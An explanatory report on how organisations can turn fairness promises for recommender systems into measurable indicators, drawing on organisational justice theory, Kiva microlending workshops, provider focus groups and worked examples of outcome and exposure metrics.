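# Turning fairness commitments into indicators for recommender systems in use

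## What do justice and indicators mean for a recommender system?

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large collection, such as songs, films, jobs, social media posts or loans, and ranks them for each user. Most people look only at the top of the list, so the order strongly affects which singer finds an audience and which borrower gets a loan. Organisations that run recommenders often promise to run them fairly. For example, the music streaming service Spotify tells listeners in *Understanding recommendations* that it takes "algorithmic responsibility seriously". Elsewhere, Spotify says its recommendations aim for relevance, diversity in listening and opportunities for artists to be discovered.

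Promises like these don't specify a quantity, so nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a service is doing better or worse than last year. One way to find out is to use a fairness indicator, a number that staff compute by the same rule every week or month and treat as a sign of how well the organisation is keeping its promise.

### How a recommender selects and orders items

Most large recommenders work in stages. Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, a page from the company's machine learning course, describes three. The first, candidate generation, has to narrow the whole collection quickly, on YouTube from billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A second model then scores the remaining candidates for the user and picks the ten or so to display. It can be more precise because it has far fewer items to evaluate. Finally, re-ranking removes items the user has disliked,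 moves newer ones up, and can adjust the list for diversity or fairness.

The scores are usually based on predictions of what the user will do. According to *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommenders, the scoring stage typically aims at engagement, such as the share of displayed items that users click or the time they spend on them. The organisation addresses its other aims, including diversity, fairness and income, at re-ranking. In this common design, fairness is considered only after candidate generation and scoring, and re-ranking cannot bring back a song that candidate generation left out.

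Some companies are starting to replace the stages with a single model. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix system in which one transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, takes in a user's viewing history and generates the whole homepage. A separate reward system scores the user's reactions for training. A series that someone watches in one night scores higher than ten minutes of a film, and a title that the user saw and abandoned gets a negative score. In a live test against Netflix's mature multi-stage system, the new model raised the company's main engagement metric by 0.24% and cut the time to serve a page by 20%.

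The engineers' choice of negative examples matters for fairness. They add random titles to the training data as examples of what not to recommend. Titles that Netflix rarely shows appear far more often among these examples than among the successes, so the model becomes less likely to recommend them. Wang and colleagues call this "a popularity prior", and it keeps the model from recommending niche titles because of noisy scores. This protects viewers from bad guesses, but it probably also makes it harder for a little-known film to reach its first viewers.

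People at the organisation still make many of the choices. They decide how much each kind of reaction counts, which lists appear on the page and what users can control. Together, these settings are the recommender's configuration. For example, when the social network X announced its new ranking code in January 2026, PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* that the system combines posts from accounts a user follows with posts that machine learning finds elsewhere on the platform. The balance between the two is part of the configuration, and it matters to anyone trying to reach people who do not follow them yet.

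### Who has a claim to fairness

The stakeholders of a recommender system are all the people and organisations its recommendations affect, including the users who receive them. *De-centering the (Traditional) user* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) also counts the providers whose items the system recommends, the organisation that runs it, and others who are affected less directly. A songwriter may earn royalties when a service recommends someone else's recording of the song. Children end up with the books that a recommender suggested to their teacher. A government agency that polices discrimination in hiring has an interest in how a job site ranks vacancies, even though it never uses the site.

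These stakeholders have different goals, which can conflict. In Burke and colleagues' hypothetical music service, listeners want enjoyment and wellbeing, artists want money and recognition, the company wants revenue and loyal customers, and a nearby concert venue wants to sell tickets. If the company earns more by favouring popular artists, lesser-known artists have a harder time building an audience.

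Some of the resulting claims are about who gets how much attention, and others are about openness and the correction of mistakes. An artist whose income depends on a ranking may want to know how it works and to have mistakes put right. A listener who reads "recommended for you" may want to know whether anything besides personal taste influenced the choice. Spotify discloses that commercial considerations, such as the cost of content, may influence its recommendations, but Burke and colleagues call such openness rare in the industry.

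### Organisational justice

Psychologists found the same mixture of claims when they studied courtrooms and workplaces. The resulting theory, organisational justice, divides fairness into outcomes, procedures and treatment.

Outcomes came first. In the 1960s the psychologist J. Stacy Adams proposed that people compare what they get with what they put in, and then compare that ratio with someone else's. As Colquitt, in *Organizational Justice*, recounts, people feel a sense of equity when the two ratios match:

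outcomes of A ÷ inputs of A = outcomes of B ÷ inputs of B

Later theorists pointed out that other rules can seem fair. Equal shares may suit a group that values harmony, and shares according to need may suit one that cares most about its members' welfare. Distributive justice is therefore the degree to which an outcome follows the rule that fits the situation, and anyone measuring it has to pick a rule first. For example, a music service would have to decide whether to give artists attention in proportion to listeners' interest, in equal amounts, or with extra for those who have the least.

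In the early 1970s the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker studied the fairness of procedures. They ran simulated legal disputes and varied how much control the parties had over presenting the evidence (process control) and over the verdict (decision control). *Procedural Justice*, by Bobocel and Gosse, highlights their finding that people thought a procedure fairer when they could present their own case, even if a judge kept full control of the verdict. Researchers have repeated this result many times. Having a say also makes people more willing to accept a decision, including one that goes against them.

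In 1980, Gerald Leventhal, a social psychologist who studied how groups divide resources, published a longer list of six rules by which people might judge a procedure. The right-hand column gives invented questions that show what each rule could mean for a music recommender.

| Leventhal's rule | What it requires | A question for a music recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The procedure works the same way across people and over time | Do all new songs go through the same checks? |
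| Bias suppression | Self-interest and preconceptions do not drive the decision | Does the service favour recordings that it owns? |
| Accuracy | Decisions rest on good information and informed opinion | Are the language and genre labels right? |
| Correctability | People can get a wrong decision changed | Can an artist have a wrong label fixed? |
| Representativeness | The procedure reflects the concerns of everyone it affects | Did artists have any say in the ranking rules? |
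| Ethicality | The procedure fits the moral standards of the people concerned | Does the ranking use data that listeners consider private? |

Leventhal had little evidence for the list at the time, and Bobocel and Gosse describe most of his ideas as speculative, though later studies of pay, performance reviews and other workplace decisions supported the rules. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* pointed out in 1988 that representation is the only criterion Leventhal's list shares with Thibaut and Walker's account. Tyler also interviewed 652 Chicago residents about their recent dealings with the police or courts, and found that seven separate issues affected their judgements of fairness, including honesty, lack of bias and the chance to correct errors. Which issues counted most depended on the kind of encounter and not on who the person was, which is a reason to be careful about applying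 a ranking of the six rules from courts to software.

The rules can also conflict. Tyler gives the example of criminal sentencing, where a judge who fits the punishment to each offender will give different sentences for the same crime, which may make the decisions better but also makes them less consistent. A recommender has the same problem because it is designed to give different people different lists. For a recommender, consistency has to mean that the same rules apply to everyone, even though the results differ.

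Thibaut, Walker and Leventhal assumed that a fair procedure matters because it makes a fair outcome more likely. In 1988, Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that people also care about procedures because they read them as a sign of their standing in the group. If Lind and Tyler are right, an artist could receive a fair share of attention and still have a legitimate complaint about how the service made its decisions, which a measure of outcomes would not detect.

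The third kind of justice, interactional justice, concerns how decision-makers treat people while carrying out a procedure. Robert Bies and Joseph Moag proposed the term in 1986 after analysing how business students described their experiences with recruiters. The students cared about truthfulness, respect, the propriety of the questions and whether anyone justified the decision. In 1993 Jerald Greenberg split the idea into interpersonal justice, which covers respect and propriety, and informational justice, which covers truthful and adequate explanation.

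Researchers now commonly work with four dimensions of justice. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues used them to organise *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later*, a review of 493 independent samples, and a questionnaire that Colquitt published in 2001 supported the four-way division statistically. But the dimensions are related. Colquitt reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.60 across meta-analyses between people's ratings of distributive and procedural justice, so people who think an outcome is fair tend to think the procedure is fair too.

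An invented music service, Larkfield, can show what each dimension looks like in a recommender:

- **Distributive justice:** Songs in Welsh make up 5% of what Larkfield's listeners play when they search for music themselves, but receive 1% of the exposure in recommended lists. (Exposure is the attention an item can expect from where and how often it appears.)
- **Procedural justice:** A spam filter wrongly removes a singer's new track from the pool of candidates, and Larkfield offers her no way to challenge the mistake.
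- **Interpersonal justice:** The software places an amateur's song about the death of his father in an automatic playlist called "So bad it's good".
- **Informational justice:** A note under a song reads "because you like folk", although a record company paid for the placement.

Larkfield could fix the exposure of Welsh songs tomorrow, and the singer with the missing track would be no better off.

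The theory does not transfer perfectly to recommenders, because it grew out of studies of people who knew that someone had made a decision about them. A recommender makes an enormous number of small decisions that most of the affected providers never see. The singer may not even know that her track has gone missing. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to the nonprofit microlending platform Kiva and argues that it is useful wherever a person is subject to a system's decisions. That seems reasonable for the rules themselves, since staff can check whether an appeals process exists without asking anyone how it feels. But server logs alone cannot show whether people perceive the system as fair.

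### Why most technical work has measured outcomes

Computer scientists have mostly concentrated on distributive justice, the fairness of outcomes. *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (Robert, Pierce and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 25 papers from 2008 to 2019 on designing fair AI for workplaces, and 18 of them (72%) dealt with this kind of justice. The review is several years old and does not focus on recommenders, but Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues found in 2026 that most research on fair algorithmic decisions still looks at how outcomes are distributed.

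There are several likely reasons. Many of the systems in the review allocated something, such as a job, so researchers naturally asked who got it. Robert and colleagues also found that researchers largely treated fairness as a mathematical property of the algorithm or took their standard from legal documents. Engineers can also build an outcome measure into the algorithm and try to improve the score, which they can't do with an appeals process. Finally, Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues observe that defining fairness for a recommender is difficult, and that many scholars simply adopt one of a few popular measures to show that their new method is fairer than an older one.

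Data is another obstacle. According to Burke and colleagues, the datasets researchers typically use contain little or no information about stakeholders other than users. A record of clicks can show which songs people chose from a list, but not how many artists complained, how long they waited for an answer, or whether the answer made sense to them. An organisation's own staff are better placed because they have the complaints and the history of changes to the ranking settings, and they can survey providers.

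### From a commitment to an indicator

Suppose Larkfield's managers promise new artists "a fair chance to be heard". This is a commitment, a general statement of what the organisation intends to do. The concept behind it is a new artist's opportunity to reach listeners, which is a matter of distributive justice.

A metric is a quantity that a fixed rule produces from data, such as the percentage of new artists whose songs reached 500 listeners through recommendations in their first four weeks. Operationalisation means turning a concept into such a rule, and there is always more than one way to do it. For artists and songwriters alone, Burke and colleagues suggest revenue, royalties, exposure, user feedback and playlist inclusion as possible measures.

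A metric becomes an indicator when staff track it over time to gauge a concept they cannot measure directly. The indicator's construct validity is how well it captures that concept. If managers then require the metric to reach 40% by December, they have set a target.

If the 40% were a target rather than an indicator, an engineer whose bonus depended on it could show each new artist to exactly 500 listeners and then stop. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues intend their indicators for monitoring the recommender and starting discussions about its configuration, neither of which requires a target.

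Even a sensible indicator needs a precise definition. Two analysts who set out to measure "the reach of new artists" would almost certainly come back with different numbers. A complete specification has eight parts, which Larkfield might fill in like this:

| Part | What it settles | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | What the number stands for | New artists' opportunity to reach listeners |
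| Population | Whom it covers | Artists without a record company whose first song appeared on Larkfield in a given month |
| Numerator and denominator | What staff count, and out of how many | Artists whose songs appeared in the top ten of a recommended list for at least 500 different listeners, divided by all artists in the population |
| Time window | The period it covers | The first 28 days after each artist's first release, with one figure for each month's new artists |
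| Data source | Where the data comes from | The song catalogue for the denominator, and the log of displayed lists for the numerator |
| Comparison value | What counts as high or low | The same percentage for new artists with a record company, and both percentages a year earlier |
| Owner | Who computes, checks and explains it | A named analyst in the artist relations team |
| Decision | What it can help staff decide | Whether to change the boost that re-ranking gives to first releases |

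Suppose 4,000 artists without a record company released their first song in March, and 1,240 of them reached 500 listeners, which puts the indicator at 31%. That number means very little without comparisons. The figure for new artists with a record company is 58%, and a year earlier the two figures were 36% and 59%. The gap has grown from 23 to 27 percentage points, and nearly all of the change comes from the artists without a company. A general drop in listening would probably have affected both groups.

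The choice of data source affects the result because an artist whom candidate generation never selects does not appear in the log of displayed lists. If 1,000 of the 4,000 artists never appeared in any list, an analyst who took the denominator from that log would divide 1,240 by 3,000 and report 41%. Larkfield would look fairer because it had excluded those artists entirely. The time window also delays the figures. An artist who released a song on 31 March does not complete the 28 days until late April, so staff will always see figures that are about a month old.

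The last entry in the table tests whether the indicator is worth having. If no plausible result would change what anyone at Larkfield does, the analyst's time is better spent elsewhere. Here the widening gap gives the team a reason to consider a larger boost for first releases. Before changing the boost, they should find out how many of the 2,760 artists who missed the threshold ever made it past candidate generation, because a boost at re-ranking will not help those who did not.

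## Which indicators do staff and affected people propose when asked?

Choosing an indicator for Larkfield was easy because it is an invented organisation with no one to disagree. In a real organisation, departments have different ideas of what fairness means, and the people whose items the system recommends may disagree with every department. The most detailed account of what staff propose comes from Kiva, the microlending nonprofit, which has worked with university researchers on fair recommendations for about five years.

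### How Kiva works

Kiva runs a website where people lend small sums to borrowers who have trouble getting credit elsewhere. By early 2026, according to Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues, 2.1 million lenders had put $2.4 billion into loans for 6 million borrowers in 79 countries. The smallest and most common contribution is $25, so a $700 loan may need as many as 28 lenders. When borrowers repay, Kiva encourages lenders to lend the money again. Kiva reports a repayment rate of 96.4%, the same rate researchers quoted for 2022. It is probably a lifetime average or an old number, and staff could learn little from either about this year's loans.

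The lenders are the users of Kiva's recommender, and the borrowers are its providers. Lending partners, usually microfinance institutions or other local organisations, help borrowers apply and repay. Outside the United States, they also handle the payments between borrowers and Kiva. Kiva also has a stake because it can pursue its mission only while lenders keep lending.

The borrower pictured in a Kiva listing usually has the money already, because Kiva's partners tend to pay out a loan first and then list it to recover the cost. If too few lenders respond, the partner has less to lend next time and may reconsider whom to finance. An indicator of which listings succeed is therefore mostly about the prospects of future borrowers. The exception is the United States, where borrowers receive their loans directly from Kiva.

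A listing typically stays up for thirty days or until it reaches its full amount. Lenders come across recommended loans in three places:

- **Search results**, which Kiva personalises using the loans a lender has chosen before.
- **Carousels**, which are rows of 10 to 12 loans under headings such as "Trending now". In 2023 a machine learning system picked the rows and their order for the whole site, and most rows then sorted their loans for each lender.
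- **Emails**, which Kiva sends to lenders who have enough repaid money to lend again.

Lenders can also let Kiva choose for them and lend automatically.

### Four ideas of fairness among the staff

For *The Many Faces of Fairness*, Smith, Buhayh and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 Kiva employees from nine teams about how they apply fairness in their work. The answers fitted four traditions in moral philosophy. The researchers call these "fairness logics", principles that guide how people act on fairness in their jobs, and each would produce a different ranking of loans.

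| Fairness logic | What it meant at Kiva | Loans it would rank higher | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence-based | Get the best overall result, through more benefit or less risk | High-impact or low-risk loans | Borrowers if the aim is impact, lenders and Kiva if it is low risk |
| Contract-based | Give everyone an equal opportunity, above all people shut out of finance | Loans that attract little money, or risky ones | Borrowers |
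| Character-based | Let lenders judge who deserves a loan | Popular loans | Lenders |
| Duty-based | Meet Kiva's responsibilities to each group | Depends on which duty comes first | Lenders, borrowers and partners |

The consequence-based logic can support both riskier and safer loans. Kiva scores a loan's likely impact from the loan's type, the country's poverty and the partner's record, and employees said internal research had found that many high-impact loans may also be high-risk. Helping someone out of financial insecurity can mean lending to someone who may not be able to repay, and unpaid loans leave lenders with less to lend to others. One employee thought this conflict was a fallacy because a lender can lend a repaid $25 again, so a series of safe loans can also do a lot of good.

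Equal opportunity also conflicts with what lenders want. Staff had heard lenders refuse to support beauty salons, and one employee said that loans in Eastern Europe and parts of Asia fill more slowly than loans in Africa. Gender is the hardest case for an indicator because the result depends on the comparison value. Historically, 80% of Kiva's loans have gone to women, who more often face financial inequity worldwide. But several employees said that women attract lenders more easily than men on Kiva. An analyst who compared men and women on the site would conclude that men need help, while one who looked at access to credit worldwide might conclude that women do.

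Finally, equal opportunity for borrowers can conflict with sustaining lending. Lenders who feel pushed towards loans they don't want may leave, which would reduce the money available to all borrowers. An employee said Kiva had "found limits" to how far it could push lenders.

Some staff had argued that Kiva was a marketplace and bore no blame for the loans that failed. Another employee called this "completely not true", since Kiva decides what goes on the site and built the algorithm that presents it. The same employee said Kiva aims to list slightly more loans than its lenders can fund. Some loans will therefore always fall short, and the overall funding rate depends partly on how many loans Kiva lists. For fairness, it is more useful to look at which loans fall short than at the overall rate. Kiva already has a carousel, "Spotlighted by Kiva", for loans likely to miss their full amount.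 *A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation*, by Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues, describes Kiva's live test of a fairness list.

### The 2026 workshops

The interviews showed what staff valued but did not produce anything they could compute. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues worked on computable measures with nine employees from five departments, who had worked at or with Kiva for 5.5 years on average. They held three online workshops between December 2024 and June 2025, each with two to four people and two one-hour sessions. Participants volunteered, and some had taken part in an earlier study, so the group probably leaned towards people who already cared about the subject.

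In the first session, participants designed fair search results for a new lender about whom Kiva knew nothing. In the second they designed personalised emails for existing lenders, whose past loans could now influence the choice. Each time they had to:

1. List everything they would consider in order to be as fair as possible to borrowers or lenders.
2. Choose the three most important factors and weigh them against each other.
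3. Work out how favouring each factor would affect every stakeholder.
4. Describe what the resulting page or email would look like.

At the end of the sessions, the researchers asked staff how they would know that they had achieved fairness for a given stakeholder. They also asked which consideration would be the biggest win for lenders but the biggest liability for borrowers, and which would be the reverse. Participants also discussed which metrics would indicate the highest level of fairness, a middling level and failure.

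The lead researcher first labelled the transcripts without a theory and found four themes: lenders arrive with assumptions and hope for an emotional connection, the most impactful loans may not be the most engaging, cultural misunderstandings affect what seems fair, and fairness depends on which stakeholder comes first. The team then found that the material fitted organisational justice, a framework nobody had asked the staff to use. The result is more convincing than if the team had started with the theory and looked for examples.

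The sorting still involved judgement, and another team could have sorted some of the same worries differently. The researchers link context and explanations to procedural justice when describing their method, but discuss information for lenders under interactional justice in their results. They also use three dimensions and group respect and information in one of them.

### What the staff worried about

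Under interactional justice, staff wanted to protect borrowers' dignity while still moving lenders to act. Much of this depends on the photos. One employee guessed that lenders who saw three pictures would tend to choose the one with a large, clear, smiling face, and thought this was "not really fair". In the 2023 interviews, someone had raised the case of a borrower who did not feel like smiling that day, or who came from a culture where people smile less in photos. Borrowers also may not control their pictures. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that lending partners helped prepare borrower profiles in Kiva's early years. If they still do, an indicator based on photos would partly measure the quality of the partner's photography.

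Staff had also found that lenders take in only a couple of data points, though understanding a loan requires knowing something about the borrower's country, the likely benefit and how Kiva operates. Kiva therefore made the borrower page a short summary that expands on request, but many lenders apparently never expand it. Several employees still wanted to draw more attention to the services that come with some loans, such as business training, health insurance or better seeds.

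The procedural worries were mostly about how much control Kiva should have. One employee suggested considering how much fundraising time a loan has left. Another proposed copying farmers' markets that move vendors between stalls so that everyone gets a good spot during the year. Both ideas would have Kiva decide who needs visibility, and a colleague wondered how much the organisation should "play God" when it could give lenders good filters and let them choose.

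Personalisation raises the same question on a smaller scale. If Kiva keeps showing lenders the kinds of loans they have supported before, they may never discover what else they would like. But familiar loans may bring lenders back, which benefits borrowers as a group. One participant suggested asking lenders at the start whether they want to choose loans themselves or have Kiva choose. Some would happily let Kiva choose. Kiva's *‘I trust the algorithm’* (2024) profiles a software engineer with more than 900 loans who lets the platform pick.

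Staff could not agree on whether to judge distributive justice by the numbers or by people's sense of what had happened. One employee wasn't sure whether it is unfair if several borrowers list loans on the same day and one fills faster. Another pointed out that loans differ, so treating them all the same might itself be unfair. Some lenders had lost money without understanding that they could, and they probably considered that unfair even if every rule had worked as intended.

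### The proposed indicators

Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues drew up a table of nine indicators from these discussions. The last column below adds a decision Kiva would still have to make before an analyst could compute each indicator.

| Kind of justice | Proposed indicator | What Kiva would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional | Borrower characteristics, such as age and gender | Which result to compare between the groups |
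| Interactional | Photo characteristics, such as the emotion conveyed | Who judges the emotion, and what finding would be a problem |
| Interactional | Depth of information for lenders | Whether to count what a page offers or what lenders open |
| Interactional | Quality of information | Whether lenders, borrowers or staff judge the quality |
| Procedural | Loan characteristics, such as time remaining, category and amount | Whether to track exposure, funding or something else for each type |
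| Procedural | Percentage of users who search versus those who rely on recommendations | How to count people who do both, and what percentage is good |
| Procedural | Users' perceptions of algorithmic tools | What to ask, and whom |
| Distributive | Risk to the lender versus impact on the borrower | How to compare the two |
| Distributive | Feedback on perceptions of fairness | How to hear from people who never visit the site |

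Most of these entries name a subject or a way of dividing up the data. None has a formula, a time window, a comparison value or an owner. Workshop participants discussed what success, a middling result and failure would look like, but the table doesn't include those descriptions.

The percentage of users who search comes closest to a metric, but it is harder to compute than it looks because Kiva personalises its search results. A lender who types in "Kenya" and picks the first loan is both searching and relying on a recommendation. It is also unclear whether a higher percentage is better, since a rise in reliance on recommendations could mean that lenders have lost control of their choices, or that more of them are like the engineer with 900 loans.

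The procedural list has a larger gap. All three entries concern the loans or the people who use the site. None of them would show staff whether a borrower can correct an error in a profile or whether partners had any say in the ranking rules, although Leventhal's list includes both correctability and representativeness. When staff discussed autonomy, they mostly meant the lenders' autonomy.

Some of the proposals in the text are easier to use. The researchers suggest tracking funding rates by borrower demographics, loan type, region and lending partner, because a steady run of unfunded loans from the same region may point to a wider problem, while a single one means little. Kiva could turn this into a full specification fairly quickly, such as the share of each region's new listings that are fully funded within thirty days, compared with the share for all listings from the same month.

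Loose definitions may also have been reasonable at this stage. The researchers wanted boundary objects, things that groups with different concerns can each use in their own way, and an early argument over which denominator to use might have ended the conversation. But the groups have to settle the definitions eventually. Until they do, two departments can agree to monitor "quality of information" and mean completely different things by it.

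### The indicators staff chose most often

Each workshop group had to choose three key indicators. The most popular choices were lender conversion, which one group understood as the number of lenders who become regular users, and the funding rates of loans that will expire soon or are nearly funded. The table of nine includes neither by name. The closest entry is time remaining, which it lists as a loan characteristic.

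Conversion is a surprising measure of fairness, since almost any online business would want to track it. Kiva staff reasoned that lenders who return bring more money, which reaches more borrowers. That makes sense for borrowers as a group, but conversion could also rise because Kiva shows everyone the most appealing loans, and borrowers who already struggle would then do worse. Conversion is therefore useful as a fairness indicator only alongside a figure for who receives the extra money.

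The funding rate of expiring loans is better than the rate for nearly funded loans because it covers loans at real risk of falling short. A listing that nobody has supported never becomes nearly funded, so the denominator of the nearly funded rate leaves out the borrowers who are doing worst.

It also depends on what "nearly" means. In September 2026, Kiva's home page, *Make a loan, change a life*, listed six loans under the heading "Almost there!" A man in the Philippines needed the last $25 of a $325 loan for a boat engine. A shopkeeper in Uganda still needed $150 of a $200 loan, which was only a quarter funded. Both might count as nearly funded by dollars remaining, but only the boat engine loan would by percentage. Listing these loans on the home page also promotes them, so their funding rate would partly reflect how well that promotion works.

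All the groups agreed on three indicators, but they could not combine them into a single judgment of whether Kiva was fair. The factors affect each other, and nobody could predict how improving one would change the rest. Each stakeholder may also see the same result differently. If a borrower receives a loan and cannot repay it, the loan still counts as a success in the funding rate, while the lender and the partner may feel badly treated. One participant proposed setting a weight for each factor, watching what happened and then adjusting.

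Weights alone would not show whether a change helps borrowers. In an invented example, Kiva moves expiring loans to the top of its emails, and their funding rate rises from 60% to 70% while lender conversion falls from 30% to 27%. Any set of weights would combine these rates into a total, but whether borrowers are better off depends on how much the lost lenders would have lent over the following years, which neither rate measures.

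In *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness*, Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) combine several definitions of fairness in one recommender, using methods from social choice, the study of how to turn many preferences into one decision. They show that this can work on several datasets. People still have to decide which definitions to include, the question that divided the staff at Kiva.

### Who was missing

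No borrower, lender or employee of a lending partner took part in the workshops. The researchers had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and they cite logistical, linguistic and ethical difficulties in reaching borrowers around the world. They relied on staff to speak for the groups those staff worked with. The 2023 study had the same limitation. Smith and colleagues interviewed one lender and one employee of a lending partner, but only as pilots for a later study, and left both interviews out of the analysis.

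An earlier study came closer to the lenders' point of view. Smith (2025), in *Measuring the Immeasurable*, describes interviews with 30 students at the University of Colorado Boulder about what fairness means in recommendations and how Kiva might explain its efforts to be fair. The students were ordinary users of services such as Netflix and Amazon. The study did not recruit them as Kiva lenders, but the 2023 paper cites it as evidence of what lenders like.

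The staff's knowledge is still valuable because they understand the trade-offs and will be the ones to act on any indicator. But employees whose job is to keep lenders on the site will naturally think of conversion, and a borrower whose listing failed might have suggested a different indicator.

Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues published the study on 25 June 2026, before the dashboard for displaying the indicators had been built. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a finished dashboard, so nobody outside Kiva can tell which of the nine indicators staff would keep after seeing real numbers.

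### What providers propose

Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) gave people affected by recommender systems a chance to design metrics. For *Recommend Me?*, they held four online focus groups with 13 providers. Six were content creators, who post art, dance or history videos on platforms such as Instagram and TikTok. The other seven used dating apps, where a recommender shows their profiles to possible partners.

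Participants first described times when a platform had treated them unfairly, then wrote goals and a definition of fairness, and finally designed metrics. The instructions for the last step were more demanding than those at Kiva, because everyone had to state which data the metric needed, which groups to compare, what would show that the platform was fair, and what would show that it still wasn't fair enough. Some of the metrics included a threshold.

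| Proposed by | Metric | Fair when |
|---|---|---|
| Content creator | Average exposure of accounts from different demographic groups | The averages are within 5% of each other |
| Content creator | Share of a user's feed that comes from accounts with few followers | No value given |
| Dating-app user | Share of the intended audience that sees a profile | It is more than 50–60% |
| Dating-app user | Number of profiles shown to someone who would reject them on principle, such as men shown to a lesbian | No value given |
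| Dating-app user | Diversity of the profiles shown, within the user's stated preferences | Every user's list scores at least 50% |
| Dating-app user | How much of the sorting and matching the app explains | It explains all of it |

These proposals are more specific than Kiva's, but an engineer would still need more detail. Suppose posts by one group of creators reach 10% of their potential viewers and posts by another reach 8%. The gap passes a 5% test if it is measured in percentage points (2), but fails if it is measured relative to the first group's reach (20%). The diversity score has no scale yet, so 50% could be strict or trivial. To compare demographic groups, the platform would need data on race or gender identity that some creators may not want to share.

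The two kinds of providers also wanted different things from exposure. Creators mostly complained about getting too little, while dating-app users complained about exposure to the wrong people, which brought one man racist messages and made others feel unsafe. If a platform reported a rise in average exposure, the creators would probably be pleased, but some of the dating-app users would have good reason to worry. Creators also thought exposure should depend on the quality of the content, which is hard to measure, while dating-app users wanted an equal chance for everyone.

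Providers within the same group also disagreed. One illustrator wanted Instagram to ban AI-generated art because she believed it was built on stolen work. Another participant made AI-generated art and thought a ban would be unfair to him. The dating-app users wanted more diverse recommendations but also wanted the apps to respect stated preferences. Some feared that showing transgender people to a wider audience would expose them to abuse. Including providers adds knowledge that staff lack, but it does not make agreement easier.

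Creators and Kiva's staff differed most clearly on explanations. Creators described posts that platforms had removed or hidden without a proper reason, including videos of a fully clothed dancer that a platform judged "too sexual". They wanted to know why a post was removed, what makes a post succeed and when the algorithm changes. Kiva's staff also talked a great deal about information, but almost all of it was information for lenders about borrowers. It isn't known whether borrowers would ask for the same explanations as creators, but it would be worth finding out before Kiva settles on its list.

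Smith and colleagues note that most of their participants were white women and many did not know how the algorithms worked. No platform has adopted the metrics as a result of the study. The researchers also warn that providers' wishes can be unfair, since a dating app that follows every stated preference may reinforce racial discrimination.

Two participants found it hard to choose a threshold, and one of them called the numbers "arbitrary". She worried that developers would treat a metric as the final step and stop paying attention to experiences it didn't capture. Another participant imagined a dating app so unpleasant for a small minority that nearly all of them left. The app would meet its fairness threshold every time, because hardly anyone from that group would remain in the data. A platform could guard against this by reporting, alongside the fairness score, how many people from each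 group still use it.

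## How can the fairness of outcomes be measured over time?

Kiva's staff and the people in the focus groups mostly asked for numbers about outcomes, such as which loans reach their full amount and whose posts people see. Researchers have published many formulas for measuring outcomes, so an organisation rarely has to invent one, but it does have to choose among them because they measure different people's outcomes. Most of the formulas belong to one of four families.

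| Family | Basic formula | Whose outcome it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Items that succeeded ÷ all items, for each group | Groups of providers |
| Time to success | Days from listing to success | Providers, and anyone else waiting for the result |
| Exposure | Attention a group's items can expect ÷ attention all items can expect | Providers' opportunity, whether or not anything comes of it |
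| Inequality | One score for how unevenly exposure or income is spread | All providers, as individuals |

### Success rates

Staff can compare two groups' success rates by subtracting one from the other to get a gap, or dividing one by the other to get a ratio. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the groups are getting closer. Suppose 90% of region A's loans on a microlending site reach their full amount, and 72% of region B's. The gap is 18 percentage points and the ratio is 0.80. A year later lending has slumped, and the rates are 50% and 36%. B seems to be catching up if staff look at the gap, which has narrowed to 14 points, but falling behind if they look at the ratio, which has dropped to 0.72.

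Comparing failures gives yet another answer. B's loans used to fail 2.8 times as often as A's, and now they fail only 1.3 times as often. All of these calculations are correct. Staff can avoid misleading anyone by publishing both rates alongside their chosen comparison and using the same comparison every year.

They also have to decide which groups to compare. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues suggest groupings such as region, but researchers have sometimes chosen groups based on the groups' outcomes instead. *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (2023) uses 2017 Kiva lending data to test ways of pursuing several fairness goals at once. Its protected group, the group a fairness method is meant to help, is loans from the 16 countries with the lowest funding rates.

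Choosing the countries with the lowest results is fine for a single experiment, but it can make an indicator misleading. If staff pick the 16 lowest countries afresh each year, they will find a gap every time, however well the site treats everyone. If they keep the original 16, the gap will probably shrink even if the site changes nothing, because some of those countries only made the list after an unlucky year. It is safer to choose the group for some other reason, such as poor access to banks, and then keep the list fixed.

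### Time to success

A thirty-day funding rate counts a loan that fills on day 2 the same as one that fills on day 29. A lending partner that has already paid the borrower waits almost four weeks longer for the money from the slower loan. For this reason, one participant in Kiva's workshops suggested tracking funding speed to spot possible problems.

The average number of days to full funding is a seriously flawed measure because it leaves out loans that never reach their full amount. In an invented example, 95 of region A's 100 loans reach full funding, in 8 days on average. Only 60 of region B's 100 loans do, in 5 days on average. Region B looks faster because the average excludes the 40 loans that were not fully funded.

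Staff can fix this by keeping every loan in the denominator and reporting the share that has reached full funding by day 4, day 10 and day 30. These shares also describe Kiva's funding times better than an average would, since most of its loans have filled either very quickly or after a long wait, and an average would fall in between.

### Exposure

Funding depends on lenders' choices as well as on the recommender. Exposure is closer to what the organisation controls. A common formula gives each item a weight that falls with its rank:

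exposure of an item = 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1)

A group's share of exposure is the sum of its items' weights divided by the sum of all the weights. *Regulating Group Exposure for Item Providers in Recommendation* (2022) computes this share for each user's list and compares it with the share that the platform's owners want the group to have.

For example, suppose a lender sees five loans, with region B in the last two places.

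| Rank | Region | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.000 |
| 2 | A | 0.631 |
| 3 | A | 0.500 |
| 4 | B | 0.431 |
| 5 | B | 0.387 |
| **Total** | | **2.949** |

Region B has two of the five places, or 40%, but its exposure is 0.431 + 0.387 = 0.818, about 28% of the total.

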